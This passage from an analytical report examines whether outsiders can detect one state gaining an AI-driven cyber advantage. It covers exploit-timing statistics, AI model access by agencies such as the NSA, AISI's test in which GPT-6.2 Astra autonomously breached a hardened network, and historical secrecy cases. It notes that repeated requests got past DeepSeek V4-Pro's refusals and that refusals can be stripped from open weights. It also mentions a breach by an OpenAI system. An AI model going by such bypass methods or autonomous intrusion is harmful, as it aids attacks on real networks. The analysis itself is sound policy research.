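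Now suppose that investigators re-examine the zero-days and find that the attacks began 90 days before the patch instead of 60. The mean falls to −16.5 days, although the attackers' behavior has not changed. If attackers instead exploited patched flaws after five days, three times as fast as before, the mean would fall to −14.5 days. The mean alone therefore does not show whether investigations improved or attackers became faster. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy avoid this problem by reporting positive and negative intervals separately, with medians.

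Zero-days can have very long negative intervals. An earlier study by Bilge and Dumitraş, cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Adding one flaw first exploited 312 days before disclosure, and patched on the day of disclosure, to a 138-flaw sample would lower the mean interval by more than two days.

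### Rapid7 and VulnCheck count different flaws

Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) gives positive figures for the same year in which Mandiant's were negative. The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5. Rapid7's figures for each year cover only flaws published that year with high or critical severity scores.

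CISA lists a flaw after someone has seen it exploited, so these intervals include the time the agency takes to learn of the attack and act. If CISA became quicker, the intervals would shorten even if attackers were no faster. If Rapid7 counted listings made after the end of each year, the flaws from 2024 had a year longer to pick up late listings, which would raise their mean in particular.

Rapid7 also found that the number of flaws rated very likely to be exploited, but not yet known to be exploited, fell from 338 to 65. It concludes that attackers now use such flaws almost at once. But the average score in the rating system also fell sharply, so fewer flaws would have received that rating even if attackers had become no faster.

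*State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), which uses VulnCheck's broader collection, reports that 28.96% of the flaws first known to be exploited in 2025 had been exploited on or before the day their CVE entry was published, up from 23.6% in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), is misleading because the percentage is a share of exploited flaws, not of all flaws, and includes flaws first attacked on the day of publication.

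Some flaws receive a CVE entry only because somebody noticed attacks on them, so they will nearly always count as exploited by publication day. VulnCheck itself published the entries for 81 of the 884 flaws in its data, so changes in its own work could affect the result.

The share fell back to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, almost exactly its 2024 level (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*), but the median time from publication to exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) help explain how both could happen.

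| First known exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of CVE publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year later | 36% | 30% |

The median fell partly because fewer very old flaws entered the data. The share of flaws exploited before publication or within a month after it hardly changed, from 38.0% in 2025 to 38.6% in 2026.

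These counts show one possible sign of acceleration. Among flaws that attackers first exploited after publication day, the share exploited within a month rose from 13% to 20%. The rise is unlikely to be chance, and it would be expected if AI were speeding up n-day exploitation. But a third of the 2026 flaws were in content management systems, such as WordPress and its plugins, and the counts cover every kind of attacker.

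All three companies can therefore be right, though none of their figures compares states. Mandiant's negative mean comes from data with many zero-days, at least through 2023. Rapid7's median of five days covers severe flaws that CISA listed, while VulnCheck's median of 80 days includes flaws that attackers had ignored for years.

### What AI does between the patch and the exploit

When a vendor releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed. They then have to work out what the mistake was, write code that exploits it and make that code work reliably on real systems. AI models can help with the reading, writing and testing. DeSouza (2026), a Google Cloud executive, expects this to put exploit development within reach of attackers at all skill levels in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*.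 DeSouza also writes that the time between disclosure and exploitation has "already largely vanished".

Much of the delay between disclosure and exploitation disappeared before AI could have been responsible. Rapid7 (2023) found a median time to exploitation of one day in a sample of 50 notable flaws from 2022. Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws from 2018 and 2019 that attackers may have begun exploiting within two days of exploit code or a demonstration being published. Kutscher, who reported the average time to exploitation of minus seven days, wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI".

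Even where AI does speed up exploitation, public models can shrink one state's lead over another. Suppose a ministry installs patches 14 days after release. One state needs 10 days to build an exploit and its rival needs 20, so the faster state has four days to break in and its rival has none. Then a public model cuts both build times by 90%, to one day and two days. The faster state now has 13 days to break in and its rival has 12. The ministry is much worse off, but the faster state is no longer the only one that can break in.

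If only the faster state had the model, it would have 13 days and its rival would still have none. In both cases the average time-to-exploit across all attackers would fall, so a fall in the average is about equally likely whether or not one state is ahead, which makes it very weak evidence of a lead.

The speed at which a state's groups exploit difficult flaws may be a better indicator. Mandiant found no consistent relation between the release of exploit code and the time of the first attack, and Help Net Security describes two contrasting cases from 2023. Attackers quickly exploited a simple flaw in a WordPress payments plugin once code was available. They took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software, despite immediate publicity and public exploit code, because an exploit had to get past several layers of protection. If one state's groups regularly exploited flaws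 like Fortinet's within a day while everyone else took weeks, access to public models would not explain the difference.

### Exploit sharing among China-linked groups

The closest thing to a measure for one state is Charrier and colleagues' observation that separate Chinese groups exploit the same flaws around the time of disclosure. They also report that the gap between a flaw's disclosure and its widespread exploitation is shrinking, but they give no number of days and write only that Chinese operators have "potentially reduced" the time they need to develop and share exploits. Six weeks later, deSouza repeated the finding without the word "potentially", but relied on the same evidence from the same company.

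Sharing exploits can make groups faster on average at exploiting disclosed flaws, even if none of them gets better at writing exploits. Suppose five groups need 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days to build an exploit for the same flaw. Working separately, they take 30 days on average. If the fastest group gives its exploit to the others, and they use it a day later, the average falls to 10.8 days.

Chinese groups appear to have shared exploits since well before AI could do much of this work. *55 zero day flaws exploited last year show importance security risk management* cites Mandiant's observation that three Chinese groups exploited Follina, a flaw disclosed in 2022, before there was a patch, attacking organisations in three regions. Mandiant had noticed a similar spread in early 2021, when Chinese groups exploited the ProxyLogon flaws in Microsoft's mail servers.

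Chinese law could also explain faster exploitation. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to China's industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. If the ministry passes some of these reports to hackers, they can start working on exploits before the public knows about the flaws.

Several groups can also exploit the same flaw without cooperating. Metrick and colleagues found that Chinese, North Korean, Russian and Iranian groups all exploited one flaw in the WinRAR file archiver. A North Korean group was using a flaw in Adobe Flash by September 2017, and a Russian group began using it within eight days of its disclosure. States that watch one another's attacks, or read the same public research, may start using the same flaw at about the same time.

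Investigators could separate some of these explanations by measuring the time from the patch to the first Chinese group's attack and the time from that attack to the other groups' attacks. If the first interval shrinks, exploit development has probably become faster. If only the second shrinks, sharing is more likely. Identical code would also suggest sharing, although the groups might have copied it from a public source.

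### A fair race between states

Counts of the flaws exploited by each state's groups already exist. VulnCheck (2026) reports that the number of new flaws linked to named state groups fell by 13% over 2025, though it rose for China-linked groups and fell for Iranian activity. To compare speed, analysts would also need to know when each state's groups first exploited each flaw, when the patch appeared, whether exploit code was already public and how difficult the flaw was to exploit.

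The best comparison uses the same flaws for both states, because otherwise one state might look faster only because it chose easier ones. Suppose groups from two states both exploited 20 flaws, and one state's groups were first on 15 of them. If the two states were equally fast, a given state would be first on 15 or more only about 2% of the time. The result would be good evidence that one state was faster, provided investigators were equally likely to notice both states' attacks.

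The state that exploits disclosed flaws faster could appear to be slower, because a noisy group's first attack may come to light on the day it happens, and a careful group's months later or never. Public data make this worse. Nearly all the first-hand observations in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data come from one network of decoy systems. Decoys mainly catch attackers who scan the whole internet and are unlikely to record an intrusion into a single ministry.

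### What is left to measure near zero

Time-to-exploit can't fall below zero for a patched flaw. If one state needs two hours to exploit a flaw and its rival needs 20, the data may record both as zero days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could not establish whether the patch or the exploitation came first for 89 of 455 flaws, because both happened on the same day and at least one had no exact time.

Some methods stop registering faster exploitation sooner than others. According to its description of its method, Zero Day Clock treats negative intervals as zero when calculating medians. Once more than half of the flaws in a sample are zero-days, the median is zero, and it stays there however quickly attackers exploit the rest.

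Attackers also gain little from further speed against targets that patch slowly. An organisation that takes 30 days to install a patch is exposed for 27 days to an attacker who needs three days, and for almost 30 to one who needs three hours. Speed matters more against targets that patch quickly. CISA's 2026 guidance recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days, so an attacker who needs four days would be too late against an agency that meets that deadline.

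A useful warning indicator would have to measure, in hours, how quickly each state exploits difficult flaws after disclosure. CISA can list an exploited flaw within days, but its listing does not establish which state used the flaw first. Investigators may need months to work that out, and by then other states may have caught up.

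## Can outsiders see computing power and AI models being turned to cyber operations?

A state has to obtain chips, models and staff before it can attack with them, so signs that it is acquiring them can appear long before investigators attribute an attack. But nearly all of these resources also have ordinary uses, and a government can hide the part that would reveal a cyber operation while the rest stays visible.

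### Data centres are easier to see than their work

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because its builders need land, planning permission and a grid connection, and satellites photograph the site as it goes up. Research groups such as Epoch AI publish data on the largest sites and on chip sales. Outsiders may know about a data centre a year or more before it opens.

Outsiders still can't see what the chips are doing. The same chips can answer homework questions or search software for flaws, and the building looks the same from above either way. The company that runs the site knows which customer is using it, but if that customer is an intelligence service, it will normally bind the company to secrecy.

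A state could also run a very large cyber effort on 1% of a one-gigawatt data centre, and nobody outside would notice a 1% change in how the site was used. That share is ten megawatts. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and rents for $2.50 an hour, ten megawatts can run about 7,100 chips, which would cost about $156 million a year to rent. In November 2026 an AI model could break into a hardened test network for $168, so the same money would pay for about 930,000 such break-ins a year.

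Total computing power is a weak sign of a decisive cyber gap. For example, there might be a 95% chance that a state with such a gap has expanded its computing power quickly, and a 90% chance that a large AI-building state without one has done the same for commercial reasons. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.06, so the expansion would raise a 5% probability of a gap only to 5.3%. A severe chip shortage would be more informative, because a state that can't run advanced models at scale is unlikely to have a gap that depends on them. But a state short of chips might still be renting computing power abroad.

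### What a model did for $168

The $168 figure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It published the result on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Zero Energy is a simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI test, The Last Ones, but that network was weakly defended and AISI had planted a way in. Zero Energy had stronger controls and no planted route, so a model had to find its own.

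AISI ran three OpenAI models against the network without human help.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The best run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts. AISI reported that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research", forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools. It had not seen this in its earlier tests.

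Several conditions made the test easier than a real operation. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions. The network had automated defences, but nobody was monitoring it or responding, so AISI could not tell whether the models would have stayed hidden. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so although they had no login credentials, they effectively began as an intruder with a foothold. AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can probably do more than the test required.

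GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be lower than 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of twelve straight successes. Other targets are also harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard in a security company's tests on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge rated Elite.

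At $168 per run, $1 million buys about 5,950 runs, or somewhat fewer if a few expensive runs pull the mean above the median. If only one run in a hundred succeeds against real networks with alert defenders, each success costs about $16,800, and $1 million still pays for about 60 successes. That amount could easily go unnoticed among an intelligence service's ordinary expenses.

Original research costs more but is still cheap for a government. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and a candidate for a US standard. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a way to halve the effective strength of HAWK's keys, which experts had missed in two years of review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage, the same as 595 runs against Zero Energy.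 Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day. A state that made such a discovery could keep it secret, and outsiders could not infer it from a $100,000 computing bill.

### When would rising costs become visible?

Computing power could still become decisive if, as CNAS warned, attackers could afford the best models for a few targets but defenders could not afford them for everything. Attackers already have the same advantage with human experts, because they can concentrate a few of them on one weak point. Most automated security tools have needed little computing power, but the most powerful AI increasingly needs a lot, partly because models can do more when they run for longer.

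Suppose a government must protect 100,000 systems and its rival wants to enter 100 of them. If a thorough search for flaws costs $168 per system, the government needs $16.8 million and its rival needs $16,800, which both can afford. If the search costs $100,000 per system, as the work on HAWK did, the government needs $10 billion and its rival needs $10 million. The government's bill is a thousand times larger in both cases, but at the higher price it may have to leave most of its systems unchecked.

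The cost of a given task was falling quickly in late 2026. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by 61% between two models that OpenAI released less than three months apart. CNAS's argument could still hold, because it concerns the hardest tasks at any given time. The cost of solving Irregular's Elite challenges is unknown, because neither model that Irregular compared could solve them.

Satellites could detect the computing a state uses for cyber operations only if its cost rose enormously. On the assumptions used above, a 100-megawatt site supplies about $1.56 billion of computing a year. To fill it, a state would need to run 15,600 projects the size of the HAWK attack each year, or 156 if each useful result cost $10 million. Outsiders could therefore expect a dedicated building only if each result cost millions of dollars and the state wanted hundreds of them. They might then see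 the building a year or two before its main effects, but they would still have to learn that it served hackers and not codebreakers, weapons designers or an ordinary AI company.

### Contracts, budgets and job advertisements

A classified computing contract can come to light before the work starts if a losing bidder complains. In 2021 the public learned of WildandStormy, a secret cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, because Microsoft protested when the National Security Agency (NSA) chose Amazon. The NSA hacks foreign networks, but it also needs a great deal of computing to store and analyse the intelligence it collects, including intercepted foreign communications, so the contract is not clear evidence of growing offensive power.

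Budgets can give earlier notice, at least in countries whose legislatures debate them. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that 2026 was the first year Cyber Command, the US military's cyber force, had dedicated funding for AI programmes. The command was using the money to try out commercial products, and trials usually come before routine use, so the new budget line is a leading indicator of American effort. Its size would be a poor guide to capability, since $10 million is tiny for a defence budget but would buy almost 60,000 runs at the Zero Energy price. Secret budgets and general headings such as "software" can hide far more than that.

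Job advertisements, university scholarships and staff who change employers may reveal a new cyber unit months before it is ready. AI makes recruitment harder to interpret because a unit whose AI agents do most of the work needs fewer operators. A halt in hiring might therefore mean that the agents work well or that the money has run out. Advertisements for engineers who connect models to hacking tools would be a more specific sign, though companies that legally test their clients' defences hire similar engineers.

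Those engineers may matter more than a larger number of new operators. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that judging models in isolation understates the risk, because an attacker's capability also depends on the software that directs the model, its tools and how freely it can act. Booz Allen is a defence contractor with an interest in selling such systems, but AISI's view that different prompts might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol supports the same point. Two states with the same model could get very different results from it, and a small engineering team is easy to hide.

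### Which agencies have the best models?

If $168 can pay for a break-in, access to the right model may be scarcer than the computing power to run it. Outsiders can learn about such access from press reports, as with the NSA's reported use of Mythos. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Alger, 2026, *US Security Agency Leverages Claude Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist*). Twelve days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said the NSA was using it, although the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

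News of offensive use took about two months to emerge. Tom's Hardware, in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, cites a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about six Anthropic employees were working inside the agency. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, writes that the employees were also helping to build custom applications.

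This was an unusually specific input sign because it named an agency, a model and a purpose. It left out the targets, the number of operations and whether Mythos made them more successful. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic had also made the arrangement newsworthy, and a less controversial one might have stayed secret. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that offensive cyber programmes are among the government's most tightly compartmented activities, and that cleared contractors have always worked alongside their operators. If so, embedding engineers was routine, and Mythos was the only new part of the arrangement.

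American defenders got Mythos later than American spies did. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA lacked the model. CISA obtained full access in about the second week of June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). Confusion caused at least part of the delay. Agency technology leaders complained that the White House had not told them clearly how to obtain and use the model (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*).

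Access can also end. By 24 June, some parts of the NSA had lost access to the newer Mythos 5 because of White House limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An observer who relied on the April report would have missed the change.

In August the NSA took a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing models, and an official said the agency wanted access to "all" of them (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The official did not name the participating companies. Testing has a clear safety purpose, but it may also give an agency that conducts hacking an early look at what a new model can do. Outsiders can't tell from the NSA's participation whether it uses the models in operations.

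### Versions without safeguards

Two states may have access to the same model under different restrictions. Thesis9 explains that OpenAI offers a smaller group of approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer cyber requests. Everyone else gets stricter safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that higher-risk accounts face even tighter limits.

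A state whose hackers are approved to use a less restricted version of an AI model can work faster than a rival that has to trick the public version and risk losing its accounts. The company that runs the model knows who the approved users are, but the public usually learns only that the access program exists. Even a leaked list of users would be ambiguous evidence of offensive use, because banks and power companies have good reasons to want the same version for testing their own networks.

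Open-weight models have no such list. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused its cyber tasks, and that repeating the request a few times was enough to get past the refusals. People who have the weights can often remove a model's trained refusals. A state that runs such a model on its own computers can therefore have a version without safeguards from the day it downloads the weights.

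### What is known about Chinese agencies' access

Evidence about Chinese access comes mostly from tenders and attacks, and less from insiders talking to journalists. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek. Tenders can appear before a system enters service, but many concern translation, planning or office work rather than cyber operations. CrowdStrike's 2026 account of the VAPOR PANDA campaign, which used ARTEX with DeepSeek, was more direct evidence of a model in a China-linked espionage operation, but it became available only after the attacks.

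Neither kind of evidence shows whether China's security services get unreleased models from Chinese laboratories. The services do not need a contract to use published model weights, and a Chinese employee who disclosed secret access would face far greater danger than the people who talked to Axios. American access is better documented, but that is only weak evidence that it is better. Officials in Beijing can read the same stories about the NSA, however, and may still fear an American advantage.

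### How long can access stay exclusive?

Several dates mark the life of a frontier model. Staff at the laboratory can use it first. Selected customers may get it next, followed by the public, and eventually someone may release an open-weight model with similar abilities. A rival with no comparable model of its own can use a guarded version from the public release and an unguarded one from the open-weight release. The time for which a state can have exclusive use of the unguarded capability is then at most

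date of comparable open-weight release − date of first internal use

and it is shorter if the rival builds or steals an equivalent model before then.

The period before a model's release is the hardest for outsiders to observe. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before releasing it in early September, so the model existed by early August. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, several days before its launch. A government with a close relationship to a laboratory could have a longer head start, and the public might learn of it only from a later report like AISI's.

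Several organisations have measured the final stage. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws and analysing unfamiliar programs, and on simulated networks. In July 2026 it estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 8 December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the lag had broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber performance.

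| Measured by | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, newer simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |
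| Barry | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier at an earlier date | 6–7 months |

All the open-weight models in the table are Chinese. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight cyber model at its release, but significantly less capable than the best closed American models. Tests of these public releases can't show how good a laboratory's unreleased models are.

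Governments sometimes get a few days' notice that a capability is about to spread. On 23 July, British and American testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a week before the model's weights were due to be released. A week is enough time to issue a warning but not to replace many vulnerable systems.

A lag of a few months can still matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every completed run. In these tests, a state limited to the older model would have failed to enter a network that a rival with the newer model could enter. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest test.

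A constant lag can also produce a lasting lead. If open-weight models always arrived six months after their closed equivalents, the leading state would have a newer model by the time each one lost its exclusivity. Its rivals would keep improving without catching up. Whether that lead is decisive depends on how much each generation adds and on whether rivals can repair their networks in time. AISI regards the lag mainly as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

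Cheap models may let a rival make up some of the difference by making more attempts. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a long run with a fixed allowance of text cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A state could therefore make 71 attempts with the cheaper model for the price of one with the better model. If the attempts were independent and each had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 97%. But extra attempts don't help if the cheaper model can't do the task at all, and against a real network they would also give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

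### Stolen weights

Theft could end a model's exclusivity long before an open-weight equivalent appeared. The laboratory is best placed to notice, perhaps from an unusually large data transfer or an employee opening files they have no reason to open. If it acts quickly, it may warn its government before the thief has the model running. But it may notice too late or never, and if it wants to reassure customers and investors, it has reason to keep quiet.

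Stealing a model's weights would usually narrow the gap between the thief and the model's home country, because the laboratory keeps its own copy. The thief would pull ahead only if it already had better tools, data or staff. It could still gain a large lead over states that had neither built nor stolen the model. A confirmed theft would therefore be an early sign that two countries' access was converging, but it would not show that the thief meant to use the model for hacking. A Chinese company, for example, might want the weights to improve its chatbot.

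### Defensive programmes are announced early

Governments often publicise defensive projects because they need companies to take part. Martin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review in November 2026 included several. Project DROMOS, planned as a four-week trial of AI on British government networks, grew into a wider effort that found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. A new £70 million ($93 million) vulnerability centre, NERV, is meant to use AI to search for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the economy.

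Britain also allocated £60 million ($80 million) to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents. The agency will supply a platform and threat information, and security companies and open-source developers will build agents that run inside organisations across the country. The first phase will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. The agency expects defenders to keep their structural advantage if they invest and use AI in a disciplined way, because they can monitor and change their own systems and decide what counts as normal behaviour.

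If these programmes work, Britain could gain on a rival without acquiring any new exploits. Finding flaws is unlikely to be the main constraint, since NERV could pay for more than 550,000 runs at the Zero Energy price if it spent all $93 million on computing. Fixing them takes longer, because a power company may need to test a patch for weeks or replace equipment that no longer receives patches. The announcement could therefore come years before the country became much harder to attack. A better sign would be a fall in the time that critical flaws stay open in British systems, but publishing this in detail would help attackers find weak targets.

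The same work can help attackers. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that also hacks foreign targets. If NERV found a flaw in a British power company's control software, the same flaw might exist in software used by a rival's power companies. A model that rivals could use for attacks can also protect their targets. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability* reports that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by an OpenAI system.

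GCHQ has a published process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for intelligence use, and it says its default is to disclose. Patches credited to NERV would be evidence that the centre was serving defenders, but outsiders would have no count of the flaws that GCHQ had kept.

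## What could a leading state hide, and what might give it away?

Every use of a secret flaw risks exposing it, so the state with the largest lead may have the most to lose by attacking and could carry out fewer visible attacks than a weaker rival. Mowshowitz (2026) applies this argument to encryption in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*. He expects that if China learned to break encryption first, it would gain in espionage and might try to use the break as leverage, but would almost certainly do nothing "visibly and loudly".

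Suppose a state holds an exploit for the control systems of a rival's power grid and wants it to work in a war three years from now. If the state also uses it to spy once a month, and each use has a 3.5% chance of exposing it, there is a 28% chance that the spying won't expose it before the war. If the state leaves the exploit unused, and others find 6% of such flaws each year, it has an 83% chance of surviving until then.

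A state has less incentive to keep an exploit secret if it can easily replace it, but a method of breaking a widely used cipher may have no substitute. Outsiders should therefore expect more secrecy around a broken cipher than around an ordinary zero-day.

### Ways to keep a lead out of the data

Masking is anything that keeps a real lead from showing in the data. A state that stockpiles exploits without using them leaves no output signs. If it does use its lead, it can pass up some opportunities so that luck or ordinary skill could still explain its successes. It can also credit what it learned to a false source, such as a spy or a patrol aircraft.

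Attackers who use common tools can hide their identity, but their attacks can still be detected. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese contractor group, QTFY, that built its own scanning platform and relay network instead. The group operated from May 2018 until June 2026, and its clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. The scanner's machines reported to central internet domains, which the US Justice Department seized in August 2026. A group that uses the same free software as thousands of others has no such distinctive infrastructure to identify it.

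Lee argues that Chinese AI models also make attackers harder to trace, because the companies behind them do not report criminal misuse. But TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for some of the work.

A state can also attack where monitoring is poor, as it is on most routers and firewalls, or in a small ministry where nobody reads the logs. This can hide its activity unintentionally, since spies who choose routers only because they are easy to enter still stay out of the statistics.

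A state that hides its lead by passing up opportunities gains less from it, and one that hides among the users of ARTEX has to accept a noisy tool. Except in espionage, a lead that stays completely hidden has not yet changed what the state can achieve.

### Ultra stayed secret for decades

From 1940, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read a growing share of the messages that German forces enciphered on the Enigma machine. Britain called the resulting intelligence Ultra and let few commanders see it. They were not supposed to act on it unless the enemy could plausibly explain the action some other way. Before attacking a convoy in the Mediterranean, for example, the British would fly an aircraft within sight of it, so that the crews would think a routine patrol had found them.

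Holding back to protect a secret source was harder to control. In June 1941 the Royal Navy learned the positions of German supply ships in the Atlantic from decrypted German messages. The Admiralty decided to leave two of them alone, the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, because sinking every ship would look suspicious. British warships then came across both by chance, and Germany lost them too. The German navy investigated, considered whether Britain was reading Enigma, and decided that it was not.

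Later German inquiries blamed spies, radar and direction-finding, which locates a ship from its radio signals. These explanations were convincing partly because they were often true. The historian R. A. Ratcliff, in *Delusions of Intelligence* (2006), also stresses German officials' confidence in the Enigma machine. Because they thought a break was nearly impossible, they could explain away a great deal of evidence for one.

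Britain hid its codebreaking lead from Germany for the whole war, and from the public until 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, who had helped organise the distribution of Ultra, published a memoir. The Soviet Union learned of it much sooner, because John Cairncross, a Soviet spy, worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943. Both disclosures came from insiders. The output sign was the pattern of German losses, but it did not persuade the Germans, who could see it best, that Britain was reading their messages.

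A hidden lead can also disappear without anyone exposing it. In February 1942 the German submarine service added a fourth rotor to its Enigma machines as a precaution, and Bletchley Park could read almost none of the submarines' Atlantic traffic for about ten months.

### One certificate exposed new mathematics in Flame

In May 2012 researchers in several countries described Flame, a spying program found on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It could spread by posing as a Microsoft update, which required a certificate that appeared to carry Microsoft's digital signature.

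Its makers forged one by producing a collision in MD5, an old hash function. A hash function condenses a file into a short fingerprint, and a signature covers only the fingerprint. If two files have the same fingerprint, which is called a collision, a signature on the harmless one is also valid for the forgery. Academic researchers had publicly demonstrated this kind of attack on MD5 several years earlier.

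Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer who had helped develop the public attack, examined the forged certificate and found that its makers had used a different, unpublished variant. In 2015 Max Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed much of the method from this one certificate. The certificate dated from February 2010, so the method had stayed hidden for at least two years and three months. Forensic examination would have exposed it even if Flame had infected only one computer.

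The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together, but neither government acknowledged it. Flame's forgery method was strong evidence that its makers had expert cryptographers and a large budget, but weaker evidence that they were ahead of public research. They might have started work before the academic attack was published and reached a similar result in a different way. The forgery also depended on Microsoft still using a hash function that specialists had warned against for years.

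### The Shadow Brokers published what rivals had partly seen

In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The first batch attacked firewalls, and its newest files dated from 2013. One exploit used a flaw in Cisco's products that the company had not known about. Given the file dates, the NSA had probably had that exploit for at least three years.

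In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers released a set of Windows tools that included EternalBlue. Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. The leak quickly gave others a capability that had been exclusive. Within weeks EternalBlue was helping to spread WannaCry, which Western governments attributed to North Korea, and then NotPetya, which they attributed to Russia.

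Some rivals had copies of NSA tools before the leak. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used a version of the tools in March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group had probably observed an attack and rebuilt the tools from it. Check Point, another security company, found in 2021 that a different Chinese group had copied an NSA exploit as early as 2014. China may therefore have known about some of the NSA's tools two years before the public did.

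The three cases show that a lead can stay hidden from some observers longer than from others. A victim may recover a tool, or a spy may learn of a method, while published statistics still contain nothing unusual. The cases can't show how long secret leads usually last, because leads that nobody has exposed are missing from the record.

### How long does a secret flaw stay secret?

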